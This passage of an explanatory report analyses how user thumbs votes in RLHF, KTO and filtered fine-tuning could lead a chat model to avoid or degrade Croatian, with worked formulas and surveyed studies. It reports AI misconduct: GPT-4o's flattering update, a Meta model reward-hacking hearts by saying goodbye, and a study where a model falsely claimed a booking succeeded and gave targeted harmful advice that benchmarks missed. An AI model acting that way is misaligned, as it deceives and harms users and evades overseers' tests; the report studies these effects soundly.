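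Noise of this sort makes votes less informative, but it doesn't by itself create a gap between countries. If 20% of voters in each example locale pressed the wrong button at random, the downvote rates would move from 36% and 69% to about 41% and 61%, which narrows the gap. Noise can create a gap only if it varies by country, for instance because users in one place more often downvote an answer for failing to guess something they hadn't said.

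The search for this report found no developer's vote rates by country, but it didn't check developers' own publications for them. A downvote rate for Croatia would be of limited use on its own. Explaining it would also require the total number of answers, split by conversation language, and some measure of satisfaction among people who didn't vote.

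## How a gap in downvote rates can teach a model to avoid a language

A higher downvote rate in Croatia would not by itself push a model away from Croatian. The user chooses the prompt, and training changes only the probability of each possible answer to it. If Croatian users are equally strict with every answer, all answers to a Croatian prompt lose the same number of points, and the differences between their scores stay the same.

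### Why strictness cancels out

The penalty depends only on the prompt x, so we can write it as f(x). An answer y whose reward was r(x, y) now has a reward of r(x, y) + f(x). A paired comparison subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so f(x) cancels.

Reinforcement learning removes it too, though less visibly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective with its KL penalty and give the policy that maximizes it:

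π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy weights each answer by its probability in the reference model times a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing each weight by Z(x), the sum of the weights over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A penalty f(x) on the whole prompt multiplies every weight, and therefore Z(x), by exp(f(x) / β), so the probabilities don't change. If two answers had weights of 3 and 1 and the penalty halves both, they still get 75% and 25%.

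Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same for a related objective that rewards the policy for varied answers.

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to completion. The individual steps also cancel out on average, as long as the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a Croatian prompt has two possible answers, one in Croatian with a probability of 90% and one in English with a probability of 10%, and both earn a reward of −1. Each time the model writes the Croatian answer, the standard update lowers that answer's internal score by 0.1 units. Each time it writes the English answer, the update raises the Croatian answer's score by 0.9 units. On average, 100 samples contain 90 Croatian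 answers, which lower the score by a total of 9 units, and 10 English answers, which raise it by the same amount.

A penalty shared by all answers cancels out only on average. If the English answer has a probability of 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 samples contain no English answer, and in those batches the penalty pushes Croatian down. Developers can reduce this noise by normalizing the rewards to average zero for every prompt, as in earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues mention. This would remove the shared penalty before the update.

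In practice, strictness may vary with the size of the mistake rather than being a fixed number of points. Croatian users might forgive small mistakes but punish large ones harder than other users do, in which case training would separate good Croatian answers from bad ones more sharply and wouldn't favor English.

Long conversations are a more serious exception, because the cancellation only covers prompts that the model can't influence, and the model's earlier answers affect the user's later prompts. If a developer trained on the total reward for a conversation, and Croatian turns earned less than English ones, an answer that led the user to switch to English would raise the total.

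So a country's strictness can change which language the model uses only if the training has some other fault. At least three faults could have this effect. The reward model may penalize the language of the answer, the developer may train directly on old votes, or the developer may fine-tune only on answers that users liked.

### When the reward model penalizes the answer's language

People who write in Croatian nearly always get Croatian answers, and people who write in English nearly always get English ones. Croatian conversations get more downvotes, but a reward model trained on these votes has almost no evidence of whether the downvotes are linked to the Croatian prompt or the Croatian answer.

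Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose 80% of votes on English answers to English prompts are thumbs-up, and 55% of votes on Croatian answers to Croatian prompts. A well-fitted reward model scores the English answers at logit(0.80) ≈ 1.386 and the Croatian ones at logit(0.55) ≈ 0.201, a gap of 1.186. A very simple reward model might calculate its score as

r = a + b · (prompt is Croatian) + c · (answer is Croatian)

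where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The votes require b + c to equal −1.186, but any split between b and c fits them equally well. Statisticians call this confounding. If b takes the whole gap, Croatian prompts carry a penalty that cancels. If c takes it, the reward model scores an English answer to a Croatian prompt 1.186 points above a Croatian answer of the same quality, although no user has ever voted for that.

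The split wouldn't matter if the reward model scored only the kinds of conversation it had learned from. But reinforcement learning has the chat model write new answers, and some of those answers to Croatian prompts will be in English. If the reference model answers 1% of Croatian prompts in English, the formula for the best policy gives these shares:

| β | English answers if the prompt takes the whole gap | English answers if prompt and answer share it equally | English answers if the answer takes the whole gap |
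|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 16% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79% | 99.9% |

In the last column, for β = 0.2, the odds of an English answer start at 1 to 99. The reward multiplies them by exp(1.186 / 0.2), or about 375, which raises them to about 3.8 to 1, a share of 79%. Halving β squares the multiplier, which is why English answers go from a nuisance to almost completely replacing Croatian within a few rows of the table.

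A β of 0.1 isn't an extreme setting. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) used it to train models on thumbs votes in their experiments for *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. OpenAI hasn't said what value it uses.

The column with an equal split is there because developers often use regularization, which discourages a reward model from using large coefficients. In the simple formula, splitting −1.186 equally between b and c avoids a large value for either one. A real reward model is a neural network, which doesn't have two separate coefficients to divide the gap between. Answers are usually longer than prompts, so most of the Croatian words in the model's input are in the answer, and that might shift the split toward the answer. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving a reward model the same answer in two languages.

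Research on reward models makes the general mechanism plausible. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes spurious correlations, or shortcut learning, as cases where a feature of the training data correlates with the right label but isn't what the task is about. According to Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, reward models often exploit such correlations, for instance with answer length or flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) comes closest to the language case because its list of misleading features includes those correlated with the question rather than with people's preferences. Few features correlate with the question as closely as the language of the answer. None of the three papers gives language as an example, so they support the mechanism in general but don't show how strong it is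 for Croatian.

Once the reward model has such a flaw, the chat model is likely to learn to exploit it during reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert offers the intuition that RL improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. For a model that is already fluent in English, changing the language of an answer is probably much easier than writing better Croatian.

The result would be over-optimization. In an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Lambert describes, a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Over-optimization set in later and more gently when the reward model used for training was bigger. A bigger reward model would help less with Croatian. It would fit the existing votes more closely, but it would still have almost no votes on English answers to Croatian prompts.

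But the worked example has a weak point. If the old model answered 1% of Croatian prompts in English, some users voted on those answers, probably with a thumbs-down. A million votes on Croatian prompts would include about 10,000 on English answers, which should be enough for a neural network to learn that English is a bad reply to Croatian. Five thousand votes would include only about 50. A model is therefore more likely to learn to avoid a smaller language, even if that language's users are no stricter than anyone else.

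These few votes can also be misleading. Someone may ask in Croatian for a cover letter in English, or for a translation, and upvote the answer. If most of the votes on English answers come from requests like that, the reward model may learn that answering a Croatian prompt in English is fine. It would have to learn to predict from the prompt which language the user wanted, and 50 examples may not be enough for that.

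The share of English also depends on how often the reference model uses it. If the reference model uses English 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the optimum at β = 0.2 falls from 79% to 27%. The model also reaches the optimum only if training runs long enough. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples can reward an English answer only after the model has written one, so a model that almost never switches language may finish training without learning that switching earns a higher reward.

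Votes are also usually not the only reward. In the experiments by Han and colleagues at Meta, the reward from users' hearts had a weight of at most 0.3. At that weight, the gap of 1.186 shrinks to 0.356, and at β = 0.1 the share of English answers is 26% rather than 99.9%. A helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 would cancel the remaining gap if it scored English replies to Croatian prompts about half a point lower than Croatian ones. But a helpfulness reward built from English-speaking raters' judgments might contain little information about Croatian.

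This route should lead the model to avoid Croatian. Every Croatian answer carries the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change how those answers rank against each other, and the Croatian answers that remain should be about as good as before. A milder version of the fault is possible if the penalty depends on how many Croatian words an answer contains rather than on the answer's language as a whole. The policy could then earn slightly more reward by mixing English words into Croatian sentences, which readers would see as degradation.

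Paired comparisons mostly avoid this problem. When a rater chooses between two Croatian answers, the coefficients b and c both cancel out, so the comparison doesn't teach the reward model a penalty for either. Only pairs with one answer in each language can teach it a language penalty, and in those pairs the rater's choice shows directly which answer they prefer.

### When the developer trains on old votes directly

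A developer can also skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly from a log of votes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present the best-known method for this, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, in *KTO*. It is named after the two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback consists of thumbs votes on single answers, which KTO can use without looking for matching pairs. The method is still in use. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to work with computer code.

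KTO measures how far training has moved an answer:

r_θ = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was in the reference model and negative if it has become less probable. The method then gives each vote a value, which training tries to raise:

- for a thumbs-up, λ_D · σ(β(r_θ − z₀))
- for a thumbs-down, λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r_θ))

The first value rises when an upvoted answer becomes more probable, and the second rises when a downvoted answer becomes less probable. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of vote counts. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the policy has moved overall.

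The penalties no longer cancel as they did in the earlier example, because the model is learning from a log of votes instead of fresh samples. With fresh samples, the rare English answers received the same penalty, which pushed probability back toward Croatian. The log contains almost no English answers to Croatian prompts, so this correction is missing. When KTO lowers the probability of a Croatian answer, that probability has to go to other answers, which may be better Croatian ones, worse Croatian ones, or English ones.

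Ethayarajh and colleagues show that adding a prompt-specific term to the reward changes neither paired preferences nor the optimal policy. If the reference point stays fixed, though, this addition changes the values that people would attach to the answers. The theorem doesn't show that strict voters would damage a model trained with KTO, but it means that an argument based on paired comparisons can't rule out such damage.

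Whether KTO would push Croatian down depends on the weights. At the start of training, r_θ and z₀ are both zero, so if the weights are equal, every vote pushes equally hard. With the same invented rates as before, 100 votes on Croatian answers give 55 pushes up and 45 down, a net of 10 up, compared with a net of 60 up for English. Training would then strengthen Croatian less than English but wouldn't suppress it.

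That changes once a thumbs-down counts more than about 1.22 times as much as a thumbs-up, the ratio of 55 to 45. There are ordinary reasons to choose such a weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly than gains, although its default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues have a more technical reason. They find it generally best to choose weights so that all the thumbs-up together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the thumbs-down.

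Suppose 1% of all votes are on Croatian answers and the rest are on English ones. Then about 80% of all votes are thumbs-up, and following the advice means giving each thumbs-down a weight between 2.6 and 3.9. With a weight of 3, English answers get 80 units of push up and 60 down per 100 votes, so the net push is still positive. Croatian answers get 55 up and 135 down per 100 votes. A weight that balances the collection as a whole therefore turns the net push on Croatian from slightly positive to strongly negative, and a developer who looks only at the overall totals would see nothing wrong.

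KTO's reference point, z₀, is a partial safeguard. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the model makes good answers more probable in a blunt way, z₀ rises too and the model makes no progress, so it has to learn what specifically made the answers good. The safeguard is weaker for thumbs-down because the divergence that z₀ estimates can't fall below zero. A blunt drop in the probability of downvoted answers therefore still counts as progress until the curve flattens out.

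In practice, z₀ is also a rough estimate that all the examples in a small batch share. If Croatian makes up 1% of the votes, about 72% of batches of 32 contain no Croatian, and most of the others contain one Croatian vote and 31 English ones. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how training has changed the model's English.

The closest experiment concerns tasks rather than languages. Jung and colleagues point out that a model good at writing but bad at coding will get its thumbs-up mainly on writing prompts and its thumbs-down mainly on coding prompts. Their method uses single votes in place of pairs, and the proof behind it holds only if both kinds of vote come from the same mix of prompts. The invented voting rates break that condition for languages, since Croatian would account for 0.69% of the thumbs-up but 2.2% of the thumbs-down.

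To test the effect, researchers trained a small, 1.6-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. Most of the approved answers came from one set, and most of the rejected answers from the other. They varied the share of prompts that had both an approved and a rejected answer. When that share was 25%, KTO left the model worse on the mostly rejected tasks than before training, according to GPT-4's judgments of 300 samples per task. With the researchers' own method, which reweights the rejected answers so that their prompts match those of the approved answers, the model still did better than before training.

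In a second test, Jung and colleagues imitated real voting more closely by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. KTO failed to improve the small model on two of three datasets. The researchers suggest that KTO may need a stronger base model to cope with such a mismatch. If so, a model the size of ChatGPT's might cope better.

The first test also had a much higher rejection rate than the Croatian example. When a quarter of the prompts had both kinds of answer, the experiment's design meant that about 88% of the examples from the mostly rejected tasks were rejections, compared with a downvote rate of 45% for Croatian. The test shows that lopsided votes can make a model worse at whatever drew the thumbs-down, but not how lopsided the votes must be for that to happen, or what a model would do if the unpopular prompts shared a language.

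Training on old votes could therefore make the model's Croatian worse or make the model avoid Croatian. The first happens if the probability lost by downvoted answers spreads over many other Croatian answers, including clumsy ones, and the second happens if it goes to English answers. If the downvoted answers share a flaw, such as Serbian spellings, the model can learn to avoid that flaw, and its Croatian may well improve. But if users were only strict, the downvoted answers have little in common apart from being in Croatian, so the model could learn to avoid the language itself.

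### When fine-tuning keeps only upvoted answers

The simplest way to use votes is as a filter. The developer keeps only the answers that got a thumbs-up and fine-tunes the model on them. Languages whose users vote more harshly lose a larger share of their examples, even though no vote directly trains the model against an answer.

Suppose users vote on 10,000 Croatian answers and 990,000 English ones. At the same rates as before, the filter keeps 5,500 of the Croatian answers and 792,000 of the English ones, so Croatian's share falls from 1% to 0.69%. If the developer then samples 100,000 of the remaining answers for fine-tuning, about 690 are in Croatian instead of 1,000.

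The surviving examples still show Croatian answers to Croatian prompts, so they don't teach the model to reply in English. Filtering should instead make the model worse at Croatian, because it gets less practice in Croatian and more in English. Losing 31% of the examples seems unlikely to ruin a language on its own, though. It may even help if the discarded answers were bad, since 690 good examples could be worth more than 1,000 mixed ones. Filtering does the most damage when strict users reject good answers.

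Filtering by a reward model's score can do more harm than filtering by the votes themselves. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1.386 for English answers and 0.201 for Croatian ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A developer who keeps everything above 1.386 keeps half of the English answers but only 12% of the Croatian ones, and Croatian's share drops to 0.24%.

Rejection sampling, which Nie and colleagues use, avoids this loss because it keeps the best of several answers to each prompt, however low their scores are. But this protects Croatian only if the reward model doesn't favor answers in other languages. If eight answers are sampled per prompt and each has a 1% chance of being in English, about 8% of Croatian prompts will have at least one English answer. A reward model that penalizes Croatian would often score that answer highest, so the fine-tuning data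 would include examples of answering Croatian prompts in English.

If ChatGPT avoided Croatian, filtering by votes alone doesn't explain it. A reward model that penalizes Croatian answers explains it most directly. This is also closest to what OpenAI has described, since its April 2025 update used thumbs votes as a reward signal. OpenAI hasn't said that it trains on votes with KTO or a similar method. If the model kept answering in Croatian, but badly, old votes or filtering would be at least as likely a cause.

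### What the next round of votes does

Developers repeat the cycle of votes and training, so a language fault in one model changes the votes used to train the next. Suppose the first round ended with 79% of Croatian prompts getting an English reply, as in the worked example with β = 0.2. The second round would then have plenty of votes on English answers to Croatian prompts, which the first reward model lacked.

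If users are annoyed by the English replies, their votes correct the fault quickly. For example, if only 20% of votes on English replies are thumbs-up, while Croatian replies still get 55%, the new reward model scores English replies 1.587 points below Croatian ones. Even if the developer uses the faulty model as the new reference, only 0.14% of replies are in English at the optimum for β = 0.2, a smaller share than before the fault appeared.

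However, the annoyed users may not stay to vote. Some will leave for another product, and others will switch to writing in English, which many Croatians speak well. Those who still write in Croatian will increasingly be people who don't mind an English reply, or who asked for one. If 70% of their votes on English replies are thumbs-up, the new reward model again scores English above Croatian, this time based on real votes, and the share of English replies rises from 79% to 99%.

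The turning point in this example is 55%, the thumbs-up share for Croatian answers. The next round repairs the fault below that point and makes it worse above it. There don't seem to be public figures for any chat model on how many users would complain, leave or switch.

Degraded Croatian is less likely to correct itself than a switch to English. The reward model can learn something new from votes on English replies to Croatian questions, whereas clumsy Croatian answers draw the same thumbs-down as the Croatian answers that started the problem. If worse writing lowers the thumbs-up share from 55% to 45%, the next filter leaves Croatian with 0.56% of the examples instead of 0.69%. Fresh conversations limit the decline because each round starts from Croatian's current share of traffic. The decline is faster if users leave or the developer reuses examples that have already been filtered.

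OpenAI has documented a loop of this last kind in its account of the goblins. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. According to OpenAI, model-written answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than its predecessor did, and OpenAI found many examples with these creatures in its fine-tuning data.

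English replies to Croatian prompts could get into the next model's training data in the same way, and OpenAI would probably take longer to notice the problem. GPT‑5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found out where the goblins came from, even though its employees could see that habit in their daily work. Few of them are likely to write to ChatGPT in Croatian.

The switch to English is especially hard to notice in the vote totals. Croatians who have given up on Croatian answers and now write in English may be fairly satisfied and press thumbs-up, which would lower Croatia's downvote rate in a table of votes by country.

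## What experiments with user-vote training have found

No known study covers the whole process, from uneven votes by country to a change in the language a model uses, but there is evidence about most of the steps. Two companies have described what happened when they trained chat models on reactions from real users. Researchers have also tested whether a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently, and have studied how rewards and languages affect each other.

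### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of votes changing a public chat model is the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. OpenAI combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes with fresher data, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and other adjustments. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

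Before the release, OpenAI's model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of them got the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and the release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

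By the Sunday after the release, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. It later began restoring the previous model.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured thumbs votes. A model trained to win thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test even if it has other problems. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect flattery.

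According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, while users' votes sometimes favored more agreeable answers. This can happen even if the primary reward has no fault. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the vote reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. The frank answer leads by 0.4 points if votes have a weight of 0.3, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if the weight is 0.6. Votes could likewise outweigh a reward that protects Croatian.

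The episode is good evidence that votes can help to change a deployed model, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the vote reward to see whether the flattery stopped. It also suspected that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI described a change in how the model treated people, and nothing in its account suggests that the model switched languages.

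### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of users' reactions much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the reward from users' heart reactions. They then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each version.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier chat models on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave those models hearts.

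Training on this reward worked, at a price:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 prompts instead of 100. Given the statistical uncertainty, the larger gain could be anywhere from 19% to 37%, while the smaller one could be as low as 1%.

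The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

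This is close to the confounding problem with Croatian. Users gave hearts at the end of good conversations, and training credited the farewell.

Real training may well change a model's replies less than the formula predicts. In the worked example, a vote weight of 0.3 and a β of 0.1 raised English replies from 1% to 26%. In Meta's test, the same weight multiplied the odds of a "bye" by about four, which would take English replies from 1% to only about 4%. The comparison is rough, because Han and colleagues don't give their β and the link between "bye" and hearts was weaker than the invented gap between Croatian and English votes.

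Meta's team guarded against one shortcut in advance by making sure that the reward model's scores depended little on the length of an answer, and the chat model's answers barely changed in length. They report no such check for language, and no results by language or country. They also gave each reward its own set of prompts, so a helpfulness reward could directly protect Croatian only if its prompts included some Croatian.

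In a smaller experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to rank answers from unpaired votes. They took a public set of paired comparisons, removed one answer from each pair at random, and labeled the remaining answer as liked or disliked. A reward model trained on these single answers ranked pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the difference shrank as the data grew.

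That result is encouraging about unpaired votes in general, but it gives little evidence about uneven ones. The researchers chose at random which answer to keep, so about half of the answers to any type of prompt counted as liked, and no topic or language had harsher voters than another. They could have tested uneven voting by discarding more of the liked answers on one topic and then checking whether the reward model gave lower scores to answers that used the topic's vocabulary.

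### Learning to treat one group of users differently

For votes from Croatia to damage only Croatian, training must be able to change how a model treats a small group without changing its answers to everyone else. Experiments with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can do this. In most of the tests, a small Llama 3 model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers collected conversations, used KTO to train the chat model on the best- and worst-rated ones, and repeated the cycle with the new model.

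In the first experiments, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful or deceptive answers could win good ratings from them. The chat model had behaved almost faultlessly in most of the scenarios, but it learned to exploit these users within a few rounds. In one scenario, the booking system was down and users gave poor ratings to answers that mentioned an error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Random sampling had produced enough slightly worse answers for KTO to build on, which suggests that training may also promote other things a model hardly ever does, such as replying to Croatian in English.

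The researchers then made only 2% of users gameable, in conversations resembling therapy. The model, which could see notes about each user's character, learned to give harmful advice to the gameable users and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. In one comparison, a chef wrote that he had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

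Standard tests did not detect the harmful behavior. On two benchmarks for flattery and one for toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training. In versions where all users were gameable, adding ordinary safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

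A user's language is a much clearer cue than a note about the user's character. A model can easily detect that a prompt is in Croatian, so it should easily learn separate behavior for Croatian prompts. A developer who tests mainly in English could miss the change, just as the benchmarks did not detect the advice given to gullible users.

The analogy fails because gameable users gave the harmful answers better ratings, so the model got more reward by targeting them. Strict Croatian users don't prefer English, and would probably rate an English reply even lower. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every update, which strengthened the manipulation but would tend to correct a switch to English. To produce the Croatian fault, their experiment would need something it lacked, such as a reward model that scores Croatian replies low because Croatian voters are strict, or a fixed log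 of old votes.

The 2% figure also can't be applied directly to real users, because they vote on very few of their conversations, while the simulator rated the ones it was given. Williams and colleagues used no real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such models could be unethical.

### How reward models score different languages

A reward model can score the same content differently in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared scores for professional translations of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. They tested four reward models, and four chat models that graded answers from 1 to 5.

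The reward models gave English the lowest average score, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.81). This is the opposite of the bias in the Croatian story. Average scores by language ranged from about half a standard deviation below the overall mean to about half above it. Two newer chat models, GPT-4.1-mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern when used as graders.

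The gap in scores between languages is large enough to matter when a developer uses them to filter answers. With a single cutoff for all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones in a set of safety questions. One bad answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Reward models are usually tested on whether they pick the better of two answers. That test would hardly reveal the gap, because the same model chose correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

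Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher for text to which the underlying model assigned a lower probability, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages. The type of training data may also contribute. Paired comparisons leave a language's average score undetermined, while single votes tie it to the language's share of thumbs-up. A reward model trained on frequent downvotes from Croatian users could therefore give Croatian low scores even if the models in this study would have given it high ones.

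Zhou and colleagues warn that a chat model might learn to switch languages to get more reward, but they didn't train one to test this. Their data can't show whether it would happen, because they translated each prompt along with its answer. Training would encourage switching only if the answer's language itself raised the reward, and measuring that effect requires answers in a different language from the prompt.

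The earlier paper *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that two reward models lean toward English and one toward Chinese, probably because of the main language in their pretraining data. This seems to conflict with the later finding on the direction of the bias, but the paper measured how consistently each model scored across languages, not which language got the most points, so both findings could be right. We can't predict from either finding how a reward model trained on a product's votes would treat Croatian.

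### Whether reward training changes the language of answers

A model can lose its grip on a language without any votes from that language's users. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) followed Cohere's Command R model through different kinds of training and measured the share of answers in which every line was in the right language:

| Training | Average of 15 languages | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Italian |
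|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning in English | 77.8% | 54.1% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| Then preference training in English | 74.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 51.0% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning in many languages | 98.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Then preference training in many languages | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning on English examples caused most of the decline in other languages. Preference training in English made Turkish considerably worse but hardly affected Arabic or Russian, and Italian improved substantially. Preference training on data in several languages did no harm. If ChatGPT did get worse at Croatian, a shift toward English in the fine-tuning data would be an ordinary explanation.

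*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides the clearest case of reward training changing a model's language. The researchers rewarded small models for solving math problems and tracked the language of their written reasoning. One Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems went from about 83% Ukrainian words to 0.3%, while English rose from 16% to 97%. The switch happened within about 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers rose sharply. The reward did not depend on language, but the models solved more problems when they reasoned in English, so training made English more common.

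The paper's results also support the idea that the starting share of English matters. The main experiment covered fifteen combinations of model and language. In the four where English made up less than 3% of the words before training, it made up about 3% or less afterwards. In seven of the other eleven, it ended above 80%. A low starting share doesn't guarantee that English will stay rare, though. One model began with about 1% English in its Korean reasoning and ended near 3% when it trained on easy problems, but reached 80% when the researchers added harder ones.

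For votes to have the same effect, English replies would have to receive more reward than Croatian ones, as English reasoning did here. Reasoning is also separate from the answer a user reads. A model could reason in English and still reply in Croatian, and a user who saw only the reply would have nothing to complain about.

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and rewarded language directly, with a bonus for reasoning in a particular language whenever the solution was correct. When the bonus was for the prompt's language, the models reasoned in that language in about 95% of cases, for the languages they had trained on. When it was for English, they reasoned in English in about 91%. The English result is weaker evidence of the bonus's effect, because some of the models already reasoned mostly in English.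 The 95% figure excludes cases where a model initially used the language in less than 2.5% of its reasoning.

A reward that depends on language can largely determine which language a model uses, at least for reasoning and when training has no KL penalty, as in Dobler and colleagues' work. That makes the last step of the Croatian story believable. The doubtful step is the one before it, in which harsh votes on Croatian conversations give the reward model a preference for English replies.

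Preference training can also make a model more likely to answer in the user's language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained models to prefer answers in one language over mixed ones, which reduced mixing without lowering scores on a Korean general-knowledge test. *TLPO* (2026) used a stricter standard that counted any English as a fault. Two common preference methods raised the share of acceptable answers from 63% to 70% and 73%, and the paper's own method raised it to 78%. Suppressing English this strictly somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

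Preference training in one language often improves a model's answers in others. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect from training on English alone. In languages left out of that training, GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's in 46% of comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. When the training data covered five languages, the figure rose to as much as 55%.

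Dang and colleagues got their best results by training on fresh answers with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.01, a tenth of the value that looked dangerous in the worked example. Their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's rankings about 87% of the time across 23 languages. A weak KL penalty seems to do little harm when the reward is sound in every language, though win rates don't directly measure which language the model used.

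Dobler and colleagues found similar transfer in 2026. Training in Spanish alone improved results on French puzzles by about 25 percentage points, almost as much as training in French. Swahili results improved by 32 points with Swahili training data, but by only about 20 with data from the next best language. A model's Croatian might therefore benefit from training in other languages, even if Croatian users supplied few useful votes.

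But some combinations of model and training language severely reduced performance in other languages, including ones absent from the training data. Training in another language could therefore make a model's Croatian worse even if no one had voted on its Croatian responses.

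## Tracing a language shift to its cause

If a language makes up 0.5% of a chat model's traffic and its language fidelity falls from 99% to 20%, overall fidelity falls by only about 0.4 percentage points. Speakers of that language would think the product had broken, but normal releases differ by about as much. On a standard test from 2024, GPT‑4 Turbo averaged 99.3% and GPT‑4o 98.9%. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 missed flattery that affected users everywhere, so similar checks could easily miss a fault in Croatian.

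To notice such a fault, a company has to measure fidelity separately for each language, which creates a smaller problem of false alarms. If it tracks 80 languages and investigates every drop large enough to happen by chance only one time in twenty, it will get about four false alarms per round. Even 100 test prompts are enough to reveal a collapse to 20%, but a drop from 99% to 95% would mean five wrong answers instead of one, which could be luck.

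### Measuring the language of an answer

The standard test is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which researchers at Cohere introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. It has 2,600 prompts that call for an answer in the prompt's own language, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. It covers 15 languages, but not Croatian. The program fastText identifies the language of each line in the answer, skipping lines of four words or fewer because it is less reliable on short text. An answer passes the main test only if every checked line is in the right language, so a long Croatian answer with a single checked line in English would fail.

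The benchmark has another score for stray words. It checks for English words in languages that don't use the Latin script, but in Latin-script languages it checks only for characters from outside that script. If applied to Croatian, this score would catch the Cyrillic word in Ciklopea's customer message but miss an English word or a Serbian word in Latin letters.

GPT‑4o passed the main test on 98.9% of prompts written in the target language, but on 92.4% of English prompts that asked for another language and 82.1% of the most complex of those English prompts. A test of Croatian should therefore include both kinds of prompt and compare the score on each kind with the earlier score on that kind.

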